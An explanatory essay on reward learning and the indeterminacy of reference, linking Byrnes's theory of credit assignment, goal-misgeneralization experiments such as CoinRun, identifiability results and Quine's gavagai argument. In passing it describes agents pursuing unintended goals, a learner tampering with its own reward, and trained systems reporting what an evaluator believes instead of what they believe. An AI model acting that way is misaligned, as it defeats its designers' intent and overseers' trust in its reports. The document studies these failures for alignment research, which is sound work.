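# Whether a finite history of rewards can settle which concept a learner values

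## How reward gives value to a concept

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a machine acts, receives a reward signal that marks the result as good or bad, and becomes more likely to repeat actions whose results were marked good. The signal is typically a single number, with no indication of what it was for. This matters little if the learner only repeats or drops actions, but some learners have a detailed picture of the world and plan in terms of people, objects and events. Such a learner could attach the same number to any of several things in that picture, and its later plans depend on which one.

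For example, the designers of a household robot might want it to care about people being happy. They can't write happiness in code, so they connect a smile-detecting circuit to its camera and reward the robot each time the circuit fires. During early training, Anna is the only person in the house. The robot brings her coffee, she smiles, and the circuit fires. After a hundred such rewards, the robot might value Anna, humans, smiles, or the firing of the circuit, since all four were present every time. The four no longer always occur together once Anna goes on holiday and a stranger moves in, or once somebody hangs a poster of a smiling face in the hall.

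*Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) describes a reward function trained on people's spontaneous smiles and used to encourage exploration. Its detector is learned, whereas the robot's follows fixed rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier *Magical Categories* (2008) attacked a proposal by Bill Hibbard that relied on built-in recognition of human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky had predicted that such a machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, which no molecular picture would fool. That is a fair answer to a worry about bad detectors, but it doesn't help with the robot, because even with a flawless detector, Anna, humans and smiles appear together a hundred times out of a hundred.

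### One reward, step by step

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a detailed theory of how reward comes to attach to one thing and not another. It covers the human brain and a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which he expects to work similarly. Three parts of the learner matter here. The hand-coded reward is a signal computed by fixed rules that a designer wrote or evolution built. The world-model is everything the learner has worked out about how things are and what will happen next, and it is made of concepts the learner formed itself. The value function, or critic, scores a thought or plan by predicting how much reward will follow.

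The world-model learns by predicting sensory input and comparing its predictions with what arrives, while the value function learns from reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes their world-model but not their desires. Someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, however, acquires a desire.

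The robot gets its first reward while holding out a cup to Anna. Several concepts are active in its world-model: Anna, person, coffee, kitchen, handing something over and, as her face changes, smile. The value function takes this pattern of active concepts as input and outputs a prediction. The robot has never been rewarded before, so the prediction is about zero. Then the circuit fires and delivers a reward of, say, 1. The prediction was too low by 1, so the learning rule adjusts the value function to give a higher prediction for the same pattern next time. It can make this adjustment only through the concepts that were active, so those concepts share the credit and gain value. The robot's concept of the garage was inactive, so it gains no value.

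Reward gives value to a concept through credit assignment. To a first approximation, Byrnes's rule is that whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. He insists that the process is a dumb algorithm that the learner can't directly control. For example, a person who wins a prize may come to feel somewhat better about the underwear they happened to be wearing.

The approximation needs a correction for timing. Suppose somebody punches a man in the back while he is thinking about last night's television. If his brain blamed the thought he was having at the moment of impact, thinking about the programme would make him brace for back pain from then on. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly replaces the old thought with the new one before assigning credit, though perhaps a little credit still goes to the old thought. For taste, the delay is far longer. Nausea in the evening can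 put a person off what they ate in the afternoon, apparently because neurons for that taste stay flagged for hours.

The robot's prediction errors shrink as the rewards accumulate. By the hundredth smile, the value function predicts the reward almost perfectly, leaving almost no error to correct. None of this learning has required the robot to distinguish Anna from her smile.

Byrnes's human example is his first bite of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. Beforehand he might have said, and believed, that it would be good, but his value function predicted only a mild reward. The taste signals went both to the cortex, where the world-model is, and to the brainstem, where hardwired circuits that don't represent cake responded to the taste and texture with salivation, hormones and a strong reward. The mismatch between predicted and actual reward corrected the value function. This raised the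 value of the concept active at that moment, something like "myself eating prinsesstårta", so eating the cake became a goal.

The learner then plans to reach the goal. An idle thought about the cake activates the valued concept faintly. A plan to get one makes the cake seem more real, and picking up the phone to call the bakery makes it seem more real still. Each of these thoughts scores higher than the one before, so the learner tends to move from daydreaming about a cake to ordering one. *Social drives 1* defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. From here on, a valued concept is one that the value function scores highly, so that the learner plans to bring it about.

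### Concepts the learner doesn't have

So a learner can't value something for which it has no concept. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes explains that credit can go only to concepts in the world-model, which may contain nothing that matches the reward well. Early in training it certainly won't, because it starts with no concepts. If the robot's first rewards come before it can tell one expression from another, the concept "smile" can't yet receive credit. Likewise, a robot that has never discovered its smile-detector circuit can't want the circuit to fire, however reliably it has fired.

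One reader objected that someone who loves two kinds of cat surely already likes a third, similar kind they have never met or heard of. Byrnes answered that they neither like nor dislike it, though they would like it if they thought of it. That description seems right for the robot too, because a plan has to contain a concept before the value function can score it. What the learner would like still matters, because it keeps encountering new concepts, and each gets a score from its resemblance to older ones as soon as the learner thinks of it.

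Credit also depends on what the learner believes. In another of Byrnes's examples, Tessa punches him in the stomach, and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. From then on he flinches at Jessa, because his concept of Jessa was active when he was punched.

### Plans answer to the value function

Reward can correct a learner that values the wrong thing, but only after the learner has acted. When the robot considers going out to the garden to look for Anna, there is no smile in front of the camera, so the detector has nothing to measure. The value function has to score the plan before the robot carries it out. If the value is mainly on "Anna", the garden scores well, but if it is on "smile", the footballer in the hall may score just as well and be nearer.

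Byrnes illustrates the general point in *Reward Function Design* (2025) with an addictive drug. Many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward circuitry would score the drug highly if they took it, but their value function gives the plan to take it a low score, and they act on that score. Some people even change the reward to suit what they already value, as an alcoholic does by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

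Training pulls the value function towards the reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the reward function as a thing in the world and desires as attached to the learner's model of the world, with a learning process that continually pushes the two towards a match. This process can only match them in situations the learner has met. In a new situation the value function extrapolates, and if that leads the learner to tamper with the reward, the correction comes too late.

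### How far to trust the account

Byrnes says he currently believes this hypothesis, but he doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it. It assumes that the cortex, striatum and some other regions learn nearly everything from scratch during life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly hardwired and supply the reward. It also assumes that a learned predictor, which he places in the striatum, takes the world-model's concepts as input and steers planning with its guesses. Finally, it assumes the rule that credit goes to the active thought.

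A neuroscience researcher sympathetic to the theory writes in the magazine Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details". In its favour, a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for elaborate hardwired machinery. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning. These findings fit the division between a learner and a built-in teacher, but they are much less relevant to the credit rule, on which the answer to the question about Anna depends.

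Critics also dispute the assumption that reward is an innate signal. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx contrasts it with the view that reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired. He objects that if reward were the innate signal, science and love would be mere means to more of it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that delivers it. Byrnes has at least a partial reply, since on his account people don't plan by the signal, and they want a concept that has gained value for its own sake. The dispute matters for brains, but it doesn't arise for the robot, because its designers wrote the reward and know exactly what triggers it.

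### Two questions about the robot

Suppose the designers read the robot's value function after its hundred rewards and find a single internal concept, C, with a high score. C is an unlabeled pattern of numbers that the robot built from camera data. The designers know that C gained value, but not what it refers to. C is active whenever Anna is in view, so it could be the robot's concept of Anna, but a robot that has only ever met Anna might have the same pattern as its concept of a person.

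Which internal concept gains value is a separate question from what that concept refers to. A comment under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) calls the second question "ontology identification", the task of finding which internal variables, if any, correspond to a human. There is a serious possibility that none do.

The answer to the second question can also change while the answer to the first stays the same. Byrnes imagines an AI that formed the goal of doing what its human supervisor wants when its world-model represented her as a single rational agent. Later it learns that she has contradictory wants, which vary with context, and a brain made of neurons. The AI may still value the same concept, but it is no longer clear what that concept refers to, and Byrnes doesn't think it is obvious how this would be resolved.

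Failing to find an answer is also different from there being no answer. In underdetermination, the evidence doesn't decide between rival answers, though there may be a fact about which is right. Suppose a flowerpot lies smashed on a patio, and the paw prints fit either of the two grey cats that visit the garden at night. The prints don't show which cat broke the pot, even though one of them did.

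Reference is indeterminate when there is no fact about which of several things a term or concept picks out. Suppose the owner of the garden has never realised there are two cats. For years she has called "the grey cat" Smokey, while the two have taken turns at the bowl. A complete film of the garden would show which cat broke the pot, but it wouldn't settle which one is Smokey, because her use of the name never favoured one cat over the other.

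The film is also a useful test for the robot. Anna, humans, smiles and the firing circuit are rival concepts that fit the same reward history equally well, so the hundred rewards do not settle which one the robot values. This is true even though training gave this robot one particular value function, which the designers might hope to read. It is much harder to say whether any rivals would still fit given complete information about the robot and its past.

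Philosophers raised versions of these problems long before they came up in robot training. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past and can't tell whether the word means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. This is the case of things that always occur together, and Quine concluded from it that reference is indeterminate. Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue", which agrees with "green" on every emerald examined so far and differs from it afterwards, just as two concepts can fit the whole reward history and diverge only after training. Saul Kripke's sceptic about rule-following raises the possibility that no fact about a learner, past or present, makes it true that it values one of the rival concepts and not another.

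## What a finite reward history leaves open

The robot's hundred rewards fit the concepts of Anna, humans, smiles and the firing detector, but they also fit thousands of concepts that have no name. To count the possible concepts, we can describe each situation by four yes-or-no features: whether Anna is there, whether a human is there, whether a smile is in view, and whether the detector is firing. These combine into 2⁴ = 16 situations. For this count, a concept is a rule that assigns yes or no to each situation. "Smile" assigns yes to the eight situations with a smile. "Anna with the detector firing, or a smile while Anna is away" is also a rule. Each of the sixteen situations can get either answer, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules.

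The history contains only two of the sixteen possible situations. Either all four features were present and the robot got a reward, or all four were absent and it got none. A concept could include or exclude each of the other fourteen, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 concepts fit the history. Repeating the same two situations doesn't reduce that number, but observing whether a new one is rewarded halves it.

The number of surviving concepts depends on which features describe the house. Anna is human, so four of the sixteen situations (Anna present, no human present) can't occur. Excluding them leaves 4,096 concepts, of which 1,024 survive. Keeping all sixteen situations and instead adding a fifth feature, such as whether it is a weekday, raises the number. If all the training took place on weekdays, about 1.07 billion of 4.3 billion concepts survive. The surviving share is a quarter in each case, but a learner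 with a rich world-model has far more than five features, so a quarter of its possible concepts is an enormous number.

### How a simple learner divides the credit

A learner doesn't go through a list of candidate concepts and pick one. It adjusts numbers, and in the simplest value function there is one number, a weight, for each feature. The score of a situation is the sum of the weights of the features present:

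V = w·x = w(Anna)·x(Anna) + w(human)·x(human) + w(smile)·x(smile) + w(detector)·x(detector)

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. After each reward r, the delta rule corrects the weights in proportion to the prediction error:

w ← w + α(r − V)x

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built their 1972 model of animal conditioning on the same idea.

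The robot starts with all weights at zero and α at 0.1. At the first smile it predicts 0 and receives 1, so the error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.1. At the second it predicts 0.4, the error is 0.6, and each weight rises to 0.16. At the third it predicts 0.64 and each weight rises to 0.196. The error shrinks by 40% each time, and the weights approach 0.25, where they add up to 1 and the error is 0. When everything is absent, every x is 0, so the weights don't change. The four weights stay equal because they all receive the same correction every time.

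The designers can now compute how this robot would score situations it has never encountered, and compare it with robots that value a single concept.

| Situation | Shared credit | Only Anna | Only humans | Only smiles | Only the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna frowning | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger smiling | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A photographed smile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
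| The detector triggered alone | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shared-credit robot matches none of the four others, and its scores are the average of theirs. It prefers a smiling stranger to a frowning Anna, and it is indifferent between a frowning Anna and a photograph. A yes-or-no concept can only give scores of 0 and 1, so this robot's value function is a blend of several of the 16,384 surviving concepts rather than any one of them. The question of which concept it values may therefore have no single answer, even for designers who can read all four weights. The blend may itself be a graded concept, something like "how much this resembles Anna smiling at the camera", but the designers didn't have that concept in mind, and it doesn't settle which of their four candidates the robot values.

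The equal shares come from the learning rule and the starting point. Any four weights that add up to 1 predict the rewards perfectly, including 1 for Anna and 0 for the rest, or 3 for smiles, −2 for Anna and 0 for the rest. The delta rule moves from its starting point to the nearest set of weights that fits. If an earlier job had already given "human" a weight of 1, the robot would predict the reward for the first smile correctly and the other three features would gain no weight, an effect psychologists call blocking. Stronger features also get larger shares. If a smile registers twice as strongly as each of the other features (x = 2), it supplies 4/7 of the score and each of the others supplies 1/7.

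A neural network could fit the history just as well without adding up separate shares, by giving a high score to Anna together with a smile and almost nothing to either alone. It also forms its own features during training, and one that it learns early may remove so much of the error that little remains to train the others. Nearly all the value then goes to that feature, an effect known as gradient starvation. So the reward history alone doesn't determine whether a nonlinear learner ends up with a blend, a combination or something close to a single concept.

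### Four kinds of rival

Some rival concepts always occur together. Wherever Anna is, so are the undetached parts of her body. The count of 16,384 includes such a pair as a single rule, because both concepts give the same answer in every situation. No reward history, however long or varied, could distinguish them.

Other rival concepts refer to different links in one causal chain. The coffee pleases Anna, she smiles, light from her face reaches the camera, the circuit fires and the reward arrives. Philosophers call the causes far from the signal distal and those near it proximal. When everything works, each link causes the next, so they occur together. When something enters the chain halfway, as the poster in the hall does, the later links occur without the earlier ones.

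Of the rival concepts "Anna", "humans", and "anything that has a face", each is wider than the one before. Every situation that includes Anna includes a human, but a situation can include a human without including Anna. A reward history in which Anna is the only human fits the narrow concept and every wider one.

Finally, some rival concepts diverge only after training, such as "smile" and "smile until training ends, and frown from then on". Designers can separate Anna from humans by bringing in a stranger, but they can't separate these two by adding situations to the training, because any situation they add comes before training ends.

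A pair can belong to more than one kind. For instance, Anna and the firing detector differ in their place in the causal chain, and the detector also fires for many other people.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new environment but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The best known involves CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted the reward history equally well. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, the researchers placed the coin at random. The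 agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent had two parts, a critic that scored situations and an actor that chose the moves. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its scores were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So in this network, the coin's location got more of the credit for the reward than the coin did.

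The actor had learned something different from the critic, although both had trained on the same rewards. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest scores just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor carried on through the wall in all 114 cases. The critic favoured the wall and the actor favoured moving right, so no single description of what the agent values would be right about both.

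When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn on the test levels, where it received no reward information.

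The 2% isn't a general threshold, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its rival called for different behavior. In one kind of maze, a 1% share was enough for standard training to produce the intended goal. In the other two, it took about 10%.

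They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a rival goal. Suppose an agent's total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separates the two goals. An agent that always pursues the rival goal then loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops once the agent is within some margin ε of the best possible result. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal does well enough to pass.

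Their remedy is an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. An agent with the wrong goal then meets more and more of the levels that expose it. This worked better than standard training in most of their experiments, but it requires that designers can produce such levels and that the reward is correct in them.

### Blends in trained networks

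The most thorough recent study suggests that blends also arise outside toy calculations, although the critic in CoinRun all but ignored the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one such goal, and others on two in sequence. The researchers then tested 108 agents in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically.

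Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted to some of the agent's choices, and used the scores to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents tended to choose objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the new feature of the second goal gained much less value than it otherwise would have, much as in blocking.

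To explain these results, Brown and Young used a model close to the delta rule. In the model, training shifts a few weights in the direction of the goal's features until the goal's score reaches a fixed target. If the features are equally salient and the weights start at zero, each feature gets an equal share, as with the robot. The networks had 4.8 million parameters, while the model used ten weights per agent and 57 settings shared by all 298 agents in a larger set. It still predicted the agents' choices better than any alternative the researchers tried, including one that allowed for interactions between pairs of features. At least in these mazes, the nonlinear networks behaved roughly as if they were adding up shares.

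The model may fit these mazes better than it would fit other environments, because every object in them is simply a colour plus a shape. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single network design. Their finding about shape seems to conflict with another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young attribute the pull of shape to their convolutional networks, but the earlier agents had convolutional networks too. The particular colours and shapes probably matter as well, since among the features Brown and Young tested, crosses had the strongest pull and black the weakest.

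### What unlimited data would settle

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given sort would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. Many results on identifiability concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent and infers which reward it is pursuing. Designers who can watch the robot but can't read its value function are in the observer's position, whereas the robot receives the rewards directly.

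Potential shaping is one source of ambiguity for the observer. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. Over a whole path the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every plan from that state changes in value by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best, and the observer cannot tell from any amount of behaviour whether the terms were added. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that behaviour identifies the reward only up to such a potential, given a fixed discount and fixed rules for how actions change the world.

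*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to a more general setting, where the reward can also take any value in situations the agent never reaches. The remaining ambiguity depends on how the observer thinks the agent chooses actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this ambiguity exactly for three models of choice, including an agent that always acts optimally and one that is only more likely to take better actions.

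Only some of these ambiguities could change what the robot does. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. In representational unidentifiability, two different reward functions rank all courses of action alike, as when one is double the other. In experimental unidentifiability, the two functions make different behaviour optimal in some situation that the data don't include. The ambiguity between Anna and smiles is experimental. Receiving the reward directly doesn't remove it, because the robot has no reward from situations it hasn't met.

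*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both throughout training. The paper proves that if a training method might return any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it might return one that pursues the rival goal outside training and does very badly by the intended one. Such an agent is optimal in training, so the method doesn't rule it out.

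Their main interest is training an AI to report its beliefs honestly when a fallible evaluator grades its answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training will give the answers the evaluator believes, even when the agent believes otherwise. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that does this.

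The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the method might return any optimal agent, but real learning rules favor some optimal agents over others. Starting from zero weights, the delta rule arrived at equal shares and never at Anna alone. Friedl and colleagues prove that a learner can end up with the wrong goal, but not that this is likely. The likelihood depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one concept over another when both fit the data, such as a bias toward simpler concepts.

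Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider how to infer a person's values from their feedback on what an AI has done. They assume that value is a weighted sum over known features, and that we know which features the person believes are present. The ambiguity then disappears if those beliefs vary enough to span, in the sense of linear algebra, all the combinations of features that can occur. The robot's history gives only one equation, that the four weights add up to 1, for four unknowns. The weighted-sum assumption is what mostly reduces the ambiguity, because four suitably different situations would then fix the weights, whereas a learner that might hold any yes-or-no rule would have to meet every possible situation.

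*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the factors behind the data into those that determine the reward and those that merely accompany it. It proves, without assuming a weighted sum, that a suitable learner can recover the determining factors, though perhaps in its own encoding, if the training environments vary the accompanying factors enough while the link between the determining factors and the reward stays the same. But the designers may have wanted the learner to value something other than what determines the reward. The detector's firing completely determines the robot's reward, so a learner that met all these conditions would recover the detector and not Anna's happiness.

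## Concepts that always occur together: Quine's gavagai

Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate rests on pairs like Anna and the undetached parts of her body. He set it out in *Word and Object* (1960) and developed it in his lectures "Ontological Relativity" (1968).

### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagines a linguist working without an interpreter on a language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether the man agrees. Listening isn't enough, because a man with words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit" says only one of them at a time, and a listener wouldn't learn that he would have agreed to "animal" every time he said "rabbit". Recognising agreement also takes guesswork, and Quine suggests repeating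 the man's own remarks back to him and noting which of two likely answers he gives.

The most that such questioning could reveal about a sentence is what Quine calls its stimulus meaning. For one speaker at one time, this is a pair of classes, one containing all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree to the sentence and the other all those that would prompt him to disagree. A stimulation is a pattern at the sense organs, such as the light reaching the eyes over a few seconds. The classes include stimulations that never occur.

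Even if the one-word sentences "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the word "gavagai" might refer to undetached rabbit parts or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or it might name the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Each of these is in front of the speaker exactly when a rabbit is.

Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it. The linguist could point to the ears and then to the tail and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes rules out parts only if the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the local expression means "belongs to the same animal as", the answer would also be yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. The linguist can make either reading fit any answer by adjusting the translations of "same", the plural, the numerals and so on together.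 Quine calls these guesses about translation analytical hypotheses. He argues that rival sets of them could fit everything the speakers say or would say, and still differ on what their words refer to.

"Ontological Relativity" adds an example from a real language. To say "five oxen", a Japanese speaker uses a numeral, a classifier for animals and a word for ox. The classifier could belong with the numeral, in which case the third word refers to individual oxen. Or it could work like "head" in "five head of cattle", and then the third word refers to cattle in bulk. The whole phrase means the same on both readings.

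In the lectures, Quine also contrasts "gavagai" with the colour word "sepia". Someone can learn "sepia" from enough samples, because further samples rule out wrong guesses. But all the world's rabbits fill the same region of space and time as all the undetached rabbit parts, and the two differ only in how one divides that region. He thought that neither pointing nor simple conditioning, however often repeated, could teach the division.

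### Underdetermined physics and indeterminate translation

Quine also thought that all possible observations would still leave a choice between theories of physics, which is called underdetermination. He didn't infer from this that there are no facts about molecules. People always judge what is true from within some theory, and they can keep doing so while they improve it.

Quine thought translation had a problem that physics doesn't. The guess that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning is right or wrong, even if no one can check every case, but the guess that "Gavagai" refers to rabbits rather than rabbit parts isn't right or wrong. In a later reply to the linguist Noam Chomsky, he said that this indeterminacy comes on top of the underdetermination of physics. Someone who had settled every truth about nature could still choose between translations.

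That last step depends on what makes a word refer to something. If a speaker's dispositions to agree and disagree determine what it refers to, Quine has a strong case. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, treats such puzzles as specific to certain theories of meaning, especially interpretationism, the view that words refer to whatever the best overall theory of the language assigns to them. A theory that draws on other facts may avoid them.

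### Reward in place of assent

The robot's training is more like a language lesson than like the linguist's fieldwork. The smile-detecting circuit corresponds to the teacher, and a reward corresponds to an adult's "yes" when a child tries out a word. After training, the designers are in the linguist's position, with the robot's scores for situations in place of the speaker's answers.

The circuit has something like a stimulus meaning, which consists of the class of all camera inputs that would make it fire and the class of those that wouldn't. Both classes include inputs the robot never receives, so they contain far more information than the hundred rewards.

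Even so, no reward based on them could distinguish Anna from her undetached parts or her momentary stages. Nor could any such reward distinguish between humans, human parts, human stages and the scattered total of all humans. This matters to the designers only if the difference could ever change the robot's plans.

In the simplest case, one robot values having Anna in view and another values having an undetached part of Anna in view. The first robot is choosing between calling up the stairs, which has a 0.8 chance of bringing her into view, and waiting, which has a 0.3 chance. Anna can't be in view unless some undetached part of her is, and no undetached part of her can be in view unless she is, at least partly. So if the second robot faces the same choice, its chances of getting what it values are also 0.8 and 0.3. The two robots would agree about every other plan as well, in any house and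 with any technology.

The result is different if the planner counts instances of the valued concept. Leaving smiles aside, suppose a plan's score is the number of instances it brings about, times the value of each. One robot gives each human a value of 1. Another gives each one-kilogram undetached human part a value of 1/60. Anna weighs 60 kilograms and lives alone, so both robots have predicted every reward correctly. On the evening before the designers switch a robot off for good, they let it choose the next tenants: a nursery with ten babies of 8 kilograms each, or two rugby players of 110 kilograms each. The first robot scores the nursery at 10 and the players at 2, so it picks the nursery. The second scores them at about 1.3 and 3.7, so it picks the players. Neither robot will receive a reward that could correct it, because it will be off by the time the tenants arrive.

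Quine would reply that a robot that picks the nursery might value humans and count them, or it might value human parts and count all the parts of one body as a single item. Its choice rules out the possibility that it counts every kilogram, but fits both of these descriptions, which will always give the same plans. We can therefore infer the concept and the way of counting only together, just as we can interpret "gavagai" and "same" only together from the speaker's answers.

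The designers have good reason to care which of the two machines they have built, but much less reason to care which of two equivalent descriptions is true of it.

### Evans's white rabbit

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans used the way words combine to argue against the claim that the rival packages are equally good. Suppose the speakers join "gavagai" to a word they use for white things. They agree to the combination when a white rabbit runs past, but not when a brown rabbit with one white foot does. We would expect this if "gavagai" refers to rabbits, since the brown rabbit isn't white. If it refers to undetached rabbit parts, the speakers should have agreed about the brown rabbit too, because its white foot is such a part.

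A translator can keep the second reading by taking the word for white to mean "part of a white animal". But the speakers also use that word for shells and clouds, which aren't parts of animals. The translator then needs one rule for animals and another for everything else, and similar extra rules for many other words that combine with "gavagai". Evans held that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard. A reading that needs so many special rules explains this badly.

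Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, lists Evans's case and one of Jerry Fodor's as proposed counterexamples to Quine, and notes that Crispin Wright and others have suggested fixes. He complains that the debate lacked a detailed account of the rival readings. His earlier thesis had worked out three: a "worm" theory about things extended through time, a "stage" theory about momentary slices, and a "dot" theory about undetached parts. If readings like these can handle whole sentences systematically, Evans's objection is weaker, because the rival translator no longer has to invent a fix for each new word.

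The designers can try Evans's test on the robot. Suppose it fetches a blanket whenever its concept "cold" combines with C, the unlabelled concept that its training led it to value. Now suppose Anna's hands are cold but the rest of her is warm. If "cold" is the same concept the robot uses for soup and radiators, and C refers to body parts, the robot should fetch the blanket. If it fetches one only when Anna herself is cold, C works as a concept of a whole person.

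### Looking inside

The designers can also inspect the robot's internal workings. Quine didn't let his linguist look inside the speaker's head because he was interested in usage shared by a whole community, but the designers want to know about one machine. They can check whether the robot applies a single internal feature for "cold" to soup, radiators and people, or has a special rule for people. A special rule would be evidence for the odd reading, and its absence would be evidence against it.

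They can also examine which concepts C is built from. The concept of an undetached human part seems to require the concepts of a part and of being attached. The robot presumably has both, because it can take the lid off a jar. If C becomes active while the features for "part" and "attached" stay inactive, that supports the simpler reading. This evidence is not conclusive, because the robot might have learned an unstructured concept of human parts, as people learn to recognise a face without listing its features.

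Quine considered a related appeal to what is inside the head. He granted that a bilingual speaker might have one particular correlation between his two languages stored in his nerves, but replied that another bilingual could speak both languages in the same way and have a different correlation. That matters for defining the meaning of a language, but it doesn't prevent designers from examining one robot to find out which correlation it has.

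A harder problem is that the designers must also interpret the features they use as clues. They called one feature "part" because of how the robot handles jar lids, but it is as open to reinterpretation as C was. Somebody could even reinterpret the whole world-model at once. They could take the robot's concept of Anna to refer to the kettle, and its concept of the kettle to refer to Anna. They would then take its concept "smiling" to be true of the kettle when Anna smiles, of Anna when the kettle smiles, and of everything else as before. The robot's belief that Anna is smiling would now be about the kettle, but it would be true in exactly the same situations. If they reinterpreted every other concept in the same way, no belief would change from true to false, and every connection between concepts inside the robot would stay the same.

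Williams's thesis discusses permutation arguments of this kind. For an interpretationist, they threaten to leave no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Some philosophers reply that certain interpretations are better because they pick out more natural properties. In the robot's case, one can also reply that light from Anna, but not from the kettle, switches on its concept of her. The designers can't learn this by inspecting only the inside of the robot, so they also have to look at how it is connected to the house.

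### Two coins and two masses

Some rival concepts coincide only because nobody has yet learned the fact or built the object that would separate them. Another of Quine's examples is the Indian nickel, an American coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. Indian nickels and buffalo nickels are therefore the same coins. But a forger could make one with the Indian's head and a different animal on the back. A novice who examined it might decide that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert would call it a fake. The novice and the expert already differ in how they would respond, even if neither ever sees such a coin.

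A new case can also reveal that there was nothing to find. Hartry Field, in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973), argued this about Isaac Newton's word "mass". Relativity distinguishes two quantities where Newton had one. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, m, grows with speed:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed relative to the observer and c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, about the Earth's orbital speed, the two masses of a one-kilogram object differ by 5 micrograms. At 60% of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms.

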